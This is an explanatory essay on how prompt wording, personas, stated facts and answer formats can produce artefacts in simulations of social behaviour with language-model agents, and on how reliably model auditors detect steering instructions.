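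The original results raise a further doubt because they depended heavily on one noun. Cisneros-Velarde asked about the agents' relationships, their opinions or their appraisals of each other. When Llama 3 70B compared its own feelings with those of the other agent, it reached balance in 76.6 per cent of runs with "relationship", 100 per cent with "appraisal" and 18.8 per cent with "opinion". Changing the noun moved the result by up to 81 points, three times as much as the PIMMUR redesign did. The PIMMUR team's baseline for the same model and kind of comparison, 60.7 per cent, matches none of the three. The team's paraphrase check covered fake news and network growth but not social balance, where the wording seems to matter most.

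Cisneros-Velarde also searched the agents' explanations for signs of the theory. Of 230,400 replies from Llama 3 70B, 3 contained "social balance" and none contained "structural balance". This is hard to reconcile with the PIMMUR team's report that agents frequently cited Heider's theory, though the search would have missed replies that mentioned only Heider's name. A model can also follow a theory without naming it. "Dissonance", the psychological term for the discomfort of holding inconsistent attitudes, was more common. It appeared in 13.8 per cent of replies in the setting that always reached balance, but never when the prompt asked about relationships, where balance was also common.

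### The herd effect

Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, had GPT-4o mini answer multiple-choice questions, told it what another agent had answered, and let it answer again. They expected the model to change its answer most often when its confidence was low and the other answer seemed credible, and it did. It changed its answer 48 per cent of the time on average when the other agent gave the model's own second choice, but only 3 per cent of the time when the other agent agreed with it, so random variation explains little of the effect.

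The suspect text in this prompt, such as "Agent A thinks the answer is B", is the experimental treatment, and no sentence tells the model to conform. The PIMMUR team objects that this text makes the experiment easy to recognise and leaves the agents no chance to interact. In the new version, the model talked to agents who favoured a particular answer, and it had to infer what they thought. It changed its answer less often than in the original design. The team reports an odds ratio of 1.54 between the designs and calls the original herd behaviour a likely artefact.

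An odds ratio of 1.54 is a modest difference. If the model changed its answer in 20 per cent of trials in the original design, it would do so in about 14 per cent in the new one. It's unclear what the ratio compares, because the paper's regression formula includes terms for the model's confidence and the social pressure it perceived, but none for the design. A smaller effect in conversation doesn't make the original effect false. People may also respond differently to a show of hands and to a discussion.

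Cho and colleagues had themselves tested two system prompts in a version with five agents, one containing "Please be agreeable" and the other "Please be stubborn". On difficult exam questions, the model changed its answer 55 per cent of the time with each instruction and with none. On opinion questions, it did so 44 per cent of the time with no instruction, 44 per cent with "agreeable" and 46 per cent with "stubborn".

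The way the prompt presented the other answers mattered far more. On the exam questions, the model changed its answer 63 per cent of the time when the other agents had graduate degrees and gave reasons, and the prompt listed the agents who disagreed before those who agreed. It changed its answer only 36 per cent of the time when the agents had high school diplomas and gave no reasons, and the order was reversed.

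Deleting "Please be agreeable" would change nothing here, although an auditor would flag it in a study of conformity. The result also weakens the PIMMUR team's explanation of the herd effect. If an open request to agree has no effect on GPT-4o mini, a mere suspicion that the researcher hopes for agreement probably doesn't explain it. But the request was short and vague, and other models may be more responsive. Naming the conformity experiment had a very large effect on gpt-oss-120B.

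### Network growth

In many social networks, most people have few connections and a few have very many. The numbers often follow a power law, in which the share of people with k connections is proportional to k^(−α). If α is 2, people with 20 connections are a quarter as common as people with 10. One explanation is preferential attachment, where newcomers tend to connect to people who are already popular.

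In *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models*, De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023) added GPT-3.5 agents to a network one at a time. Each newcomer saw a list of the existing members' random three-character names and friend counts, and chose a fixed number of them to connect to. De Marzo and colleagues then ran a removal test by hiding the friend counts.

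A few agents became very popular even without the numbers, because GPT-3.5 had a bias toward certain combinations of characters in their names. This initially made the numbers seem unnecessary. De Marzo and colleagues therefore reshuffled the names at every step and repeated both versions of the test.

| | Same names throughout | Names reshuffled at every step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers of friends shown | A few agents take nearly all the connections | A power law, with α = 1.93 |
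| Numbers of friends hidden | Uneven, because of favourite names | A random network |

Only the right-hand column shows the effect of the numbers. A researcher who had kept the names fixed would have found an uneven network with or without the numbers, and might have concluded that they had no effect. A removal test can therefore miss a real effect if something else in the prompt produces a similar pattern.

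The PIMMUR team replaced the numbers with conversations between agents. Each of 300 agents arrived with a profile, talked to every existing member, wrote a one-sentence impression of each, and chose up to three friends. The power law still appeared, with an exponent of 2.13, compared with 1.90 in the rerun of the original design. The difference could easily be chance. With reworded prompts, the exponents were 2.23 and 2.14.

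The reported pattern held up in this case, but the test was weak. The interval for the difference between the exponents is wide, from −0.37 to 0.84, and in a network of 300 agents a power law is hard to tell apart from other uneven distributions. The pattern may also have a different cause, because agents in the new design no longer saw who was popular. The friendliest characters may have attracted most of the newcomers instead. Preferential attachment should favour agents who joined early, because they have had longer to collect friends. De Marzo and colleagues used this early advantage to identify the effect of the names, and the same check would work on the new network.

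### Four kinds of artefact

The reruns suggest a short classification of what a prompt can do to a result.

| Artefact | How it arises | What the removal test should find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An ordered bias reported as emergent | The prompt tells the model to show the behaviour | The effect shrinks |
| A suppressed tendency | The prompt tells the model to avoid the behaviour | The effect grows |
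| A textbook pattern acted out | The model recognises the set-up and produces the known result | Little change, until the researcher disguises the set-up |
| An instruction repeated in the reasoning | The model gives the prompt's own words as its reason | The borrowed reason disappears, and the conclusion may change |

The fake news study is a good example of a bias that the prompt instructs agents to show, and the telephone game is a fair example of a tendency that the prompt suppresses. An auditor who looks only for text that favours the hypothesis will miss suppression. For example, a researcher might test whether agents panic in a fire, tell them to "stay calm and follow the signs", and report that language models stay calm in emergencies.

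The evidence for a textbook pattern in the social balance study is weaker, because the redesign also changed many other things. Bose's conformity experiment better shows that a model can act out a known result, though naming the effect may have worked as an instruction. The favourite names in the network study fit none of the four kinds, because they come from the model's own preferences rather than from any sentence in the prompt.

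When an agent repeats an instruction in its reasoning, its bias usually comes from the prompt. The PIMMUR team found that agents in a fake news simulation copied the prompt's sentence about confirmation bias into their reasoning and then accepted the story. Without that sentence, agents often asked for independent verification first. They used basic geography to reject a false story about hurricanes at the equator, and in nearly all simulations every agent disbelieved the story within five rounds. The team gives examples but doesn't count how often agents quoted the prompt.

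A researcher can count how often phrases from the prompt appear in the existing transcripts without running the model again, and compare the decisions of agents that quote the suspect sentence with those of agents that don't. Because a model's stated reasons can be incomplete, this search can pick out sentences for a removal test but can't replace the test.

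## Can an auditor tell a steering instruction from a persona, a fact or a format rule?

Most verdicts on steering depend on someone reading the prompt, because no one is going to rerun hundreds of published simulations with one sentence deleted. *The PIMMUR Principles* tested how reliable such readings are by comparing its six auditor models with a human verdict on 33 simulations from 20 randomly chosen papers. It used Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two judges agree beyond chance.

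### How well the auditors agree

Imagine that a person and a model each audit 40 prompts. Each passes 20, and they reach the same verdict on 32, or 80 per cent. Two judges who passed half of the prompts at random would agree on 50 per cent. If p is the actual agreement and c the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The correction matters most when one verdict is rare. In the PIMMUR team's check of how its models had screened papers for the review, the models matched the human decision on 97 of 100. The models and humans both rejected most papers, so chance alone would have produced 67.3 per cent agreement, and kappa was 0.91.

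Agreement about steering was much lower, with a mean kappa of 0.49. The table also gives the share of all audited prompts that each model passed.

| Auditor model | Kappa with the human verdict | Prompts passed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 0.61 | 54.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 0.61 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.54 | 50.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 41.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.46 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.24 | 73.1 |

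If the human coders passed about half of the 33 simulations, as they did in the pilot, the best models agreed with them on about 27 and the worst on about 20. Guessing would give 16 or 17. The usual approximation gives 95 per cent intervals for chance-corrected agreement of roughly 0.3 to 0.9 for the best models and −0.1 to 0.6 for the worst. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because simulations from the same paper tend to share wording. The sample shows that a typical auditor does better than chance but often disagrees with people. It isn't enough to rank the models reliably.

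The pass rates are much more certain because they are based on several hundred prompts. The review would have reported that 72 per cent of studies steer their agents if GPT-5.6 had been the only auditor, and 27 per cent if Gemini had been. Among the 17 studies of persuasion and debate with usable prompts, GPT-5.6 passed one and Gemini passed 14.

Part of this disagreement is only about how strict to be. A model that passes 28 per cent of prompts can reach a kappa of at most about 0.56 with a person who passes half. GPT-5.6 came fairly close to that. Gemini's maximum was similar, about 0.54, but it reached less than half of that. If both models were as strict with the 33 simulations as they were overall, the human coders would have agreed with about nine in ten of GPT-5.6's passes and six in ten of Gemini's. A researcher who checks a prompt with a single model therefore learns more from a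 strict auditor's pass than from a lenient one's.

The human verdict isn't a perfect standard either, because the coders were also predicting what a sentence would do without running the experiment.

### The dispute over personality traits

The PIMMUR team noticed one systematic disagreement, in which the models often flagged personality traits as steering while the human coders accepted them. This is surprising because persona settings are acceptable under the auditor prompt.

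The coders had a good reason to accept personality traits. The Profile criterion requires agents with different backgrounds, and personality is one way to meet it. If traits counted as steering, many studies could meet this criterion only by violating the one on steering. The team says the models mislabelled these prompts, which is correct under its rules, but their labels may reflect a real weakness in the exemption.

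*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* shows how strongly a single persona sentence can affect a model's answers. Joy Bose tested whether a model was more willing to grant another agent's demanding request if that agent had first done it an unrequested favour. Some agents were given a persona that was "warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly", and others one that was "skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others". Agents with the warm persona agreed 100 per cent of the time and those with the sceptical persona about 0 per cent, with or without the favour.

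Mixing the personas wouldn't solve this problem. If half of the agents were warm and half sceptical, the group would look realistically varied, but about 50 per cent would agree with or without a favour.

Personas also changed how often models conformed. When the prompt named the experiment, Llama 3.3 70B followed the group in 0.4 per cent of trials without a persona and in 46.2 per cent with the warm persona. The sceptical persona eliminated conformity in all three models tested.

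The wording of the personas overlaps with what these experiments measure, since an agent that "values group harmony" has nearly been told to go along with the group. Bose acknowledges this and attributes the results to two particular sentences, not to agreeableness as a trait. However, the warm persona didn't work as a simple order. Llama 3.3 70B with the same persona followed the group in only 3.8 per cent of trials when made-up symbols replaced the lines of the textbook task.

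The overlap suggests a test that an auditor can apply by reading the prompt. A persona fails if it names the behaviour being measured, or its opposite. In the car park study, "a retired nurse who has lived here for thirty years" passes and "a retired nurse who hates to disagree with anyone" fails. The result depends on what the study measures, so "comfortable disagreeing with others" fails in an experiment on conformity but passes in one on gambling.

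### Personas that affect unrelated choices

A persona can pass the naming test and still change the result. The sceptical persona doesn't mention risk, but it reversed the framing effect in gpt-oss-120B. When the prompt named the effect, adding this persona changed the score from 0.619 to −0.319, so the model gambled more when the question was framed in terms of gains than losses.

The persona may have led the model to defy the result named in the prompt, but that can't be the whole explanation. In the textbook scenario with no mention of framing, the model with the sceptical persona chose the safe option in about half the runs, down from nearly all of them, whether the question was worded in terms of gains or losses.

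In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of spillover in all 13 models they tested. They gave a simulated user a preference for either risk or safety, then asked about something unrelated, such as whether the user would choose a tangerine or a pewter phone case. Changing the risk preference also changed the choice of colour.

Adding that the user has no preference about colour often does not stop a persona from affecting the model's choice of colour. Ren and colleagues tried such statements in five open-weight models, using 477 artificial test cases that covered colour and one other unrelated attribute. They counted a case as sensitive if the persona moved the unrelated choice by more than 15 percentage points. Between 37.7 and 76.3 per cent of cases remained sensitive, depending on the model. Stating a definite preference reduced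 this to at most 3.6 per cent, but then the prompt determines the choice.

Asking the model whether it has understood the persona doesn't reveal the problem, because models often reported the neutral preference correctly but still made choices affected by the attitude to risk. Ren and colleagues intervened in the models' internal activity and traced most of the spillover to the point where the model rereads the persona to compare the options. Blocking this rereading removed 72 to 88 per cent of the unwanted shift but also nearly all of the persona's intended effect, so there was no simple way to remove only the unwanted shift.

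### Should personas be exempt?

The main argument for the exemption is that simulated societies need variety. Agents that are copies of one model can reach a consensus that reflects the model's own bias, and a researcher could mistake that consensus for the result of a social process. A ban on personality traits would make such a consensus more likely, and it would also rule out legitimate studies of how people with a given trait behave.

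The main argument against exempting personas is that almost any order can be rewritten as one. "Follow your neighbours" becomes "You are someone who follows your neighbours", and a model trained to follow instructions may well treat the two alike. An auditor that applied the exemption literally would flag the first and pass the second.

Assigning traits by a rule unrelated to the hypothesis answers part of this objection. In its fake news rerun, the PIMMUR team randomly made each agent high or low on each of the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits. This prevents a researcher from choosing personas that favor the hypothesis, but a persona can still mask the treatment's effect, as happened in the reciprocity experiment. Researchers should therefore also report the results separately for each persona.

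### Facts

Auditors have to allow facts in a prompt, because the treatment is often a fact. In an anchoring study, for example, *The PIMMUR Principles* allows the prompt to give the anchor number but not to add "pay attention to this item".

Whether a sentence counts as steering depends on what kind of sentence it is, not on how much it influences the answer. An auditor who judged by influence would reject the anchor number, which is permitted, and accept an order to pay attention to it, which is forbidden. When the quantities were invented, gpt-oss-120B already nearly repeated the anchor, so such an order could hardly have increased the effect.

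Statements about other people are harder to classify. The auditor's instructions exempt simple records of what others did or said, which should cover "Agent A thinks the answer is B" in the herd experiment. But the PIMMUR team writes in its methods section that putting other agents' answers into the prompt violates Minimal-Control. The exemption seems the better guide here because the statement about Agent A is the experimental treatment.

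Even an irrelevant fact can distort a result. Ren and colleagues asked simulated investors to choose between a volatile fund and a stable one, and described the colour of each fund's brochure. The prompts stated that the colours were random and that the investor had no colour preference. When the volatile fund had the vivid brochure, a taste for risk raised the share choosing that fund by 95.0 percentage points on average. When the colours were swapped, the increase was 69.5 points. The 25.5-point gap came from three of the five models, and telling the models to ignore the colours didn't remove it.

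The safer rule is to treat any fact that differs between conditions, or is attached to only one option, as part of the treatment, even if the researcher didn't intend it to be. This rule covers the brochure colours, which a reader would probably dismiss as harmless background.

### Order, labels and the form of the question

Format requirements appear safest, since they don't mention the behaviour under study. In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) tested how much such details matter. They showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as countries, and asked which of the last two was closer to the first. They drew the sets at random, so a set's position and label should not have affected the answers overall. They asked about each of 180 groups of sets in 32 ways.

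| Feature of the prompt | GPT-4's answers |
| --- | --- |
| Order | It chose the option listed first in 63 per cent of cases |
| Labels | It chose B over C in 74 per cent of cases |
| Asking which set is "closer" instead of "farther" | Choice of the first option rose from 56 to 70 per cent |
| Asking for an explanation | Choice of the first option fell from 68 to 58 per cent |

The version that most people would write was also the most biased. It labelled the sets A, B and C in that order and asked which was closer, and GPT-4 chose B in 92 per cent of cases. Replacing the letters with symbols weakened the preference for one label, but increased how often the first option was chosen from 54 to 73 per cent.

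Telling GPT-4 that the order and labels were random had almost no effect, although a similar disclosure about prices had helped in Gui and Toubia's grocery experiment. This may be because a price suggests something about the shop, which the disclosure can correct, while the letter B suggests nothing about a set of countries. Taking the majority answer across all 32 versions removed the bias. GPT-4 is an old model, but Brucks and Toubia found similar problems in Llama 3.1. A different version of the prompt caused the most bias in that model.

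A model's preference for one answer label can look like a moral conviction. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) repeated a study in which models decided whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" almost entirely reversed the apparent values of Llama 2 7B.

The scenarios were part of the cause. In the dilemmas about age, Case 1 spared the older people 6,385 times and the younger people 2,071 times. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore spare the older people in 76 per cent of these dilemmas, and one that always chose the second option would spare them in 24 per cent. When the options were labelled with letters, Llama 2 nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer.

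Oh and Demberg then balanced the scenarios and compared answers to the same dilemmas. The new labels changed 20 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's answers and 53 per cent of those from the much smaller Llama 2, close to the half or so that would change if answers were picked by coin flip.

### When balancing the order hides the problem

Swapping the options in half of the runs is the standard remedy, but it can make a model that ignores the question look neutral. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) asked nine models for one-letter answers to 18 dilemmas, 20 times with the options in each order. In one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B every time. Because the options had swapped places in half of the runs, it chose each one exactly half the time, as an undecided model might.

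Opus favoured the same letter in both orders of the options in 11 of the 18 dilemmas. An undecided model would do so in about six by chance. These runs went through a subscription client. The number fell to seven when the researchers used the developer interface directly, and to four when they also turned on reasoning. Auditors can detect this bias towards a letter by recording the letters as well as the choices, and reporting how often the letter stays the same when the options are swapped.

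A format requirement can also make a model give an answer when it would otherwise decline to. Through the developer interface, Opus refused about one request in ten, sometimes explaining that a single letter would distort a judgement that depended on the situation. In a later comparison, it refused 85 of 720 requests without a system prompt and none with a typical system prompt for an agent. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the extra options "equal preference" and "depends". When asked directly about their preferences, the models chose one of these 48.2 to 100 per cent of the time. A study that allowed only two answers would have recorded firm preferences in those cases.

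Researchers disagree about whether forced choices generally exaggerate or weaken an effect. The literature review in *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites one study in which choices became almost random after correcting for the order and labels of the options, another in which cultural effects grew when models could answer freely, and a third that found little difference. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Mistral 7B was the most biased of three models when given fixed options and the least biased when giving open answers.

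The answer format doesn't always affect the results. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) had GPT-5.4 play 50 characters in 500 workplace scenarios, first choosing one of three strategies for handling emotions and then rating each strategy from 1 to 5. Both formats produced largely the same links between personality and strategy, including that conscientious characters showed their real feelings less often.

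### Borderline prompts

The table shows how three rules apply to five borderline sentences. The first, the coding rule, is whether the study would still run without the sentence but plausibly lose its effect. The second is the exemption list in the auditor prompt. The third is the naming test, which a sentence fails if it names the behaviour that the study measures in the agent reading it.

| Study and sentence | Coding rule | Exemption list | Naming test |
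| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do agents resist a majority? "You are comfortable disagreeing with others." | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Do agents prefer a safe option to a gamble? The same sentence. | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Do agents follow the herd? "Agent A thinks the answer is B." | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Does a donor change their mind? The persuader reads, "Convince the donor to give." | Accept | Reject | Accept |
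| Does the model have firm moral preferences? "Answer A or B and nothing else." | Reject | Accept | Accept |

The first sentence should be removed unless the study is about how people with that trait respond to pressure. The exemption list leads to the wrong result for the persuader because it has no general exception for procedural instructions.

The format requirement could create the result in the moral question, since the firm preference might disappear if the model could answer "undecided". The researcher can keep fixed options and test how much of the preference depends on the format by adding that answer and swapping the order of the others.

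The sceptical persona in the gambling study passes all three rules, and a careful human reader would probably accept it too. Yet nearly identical wording made gpt-oss-120B choose the safe option about half as often. For a sentence like this, the auditor can only recommend rerunning the experiment without it.
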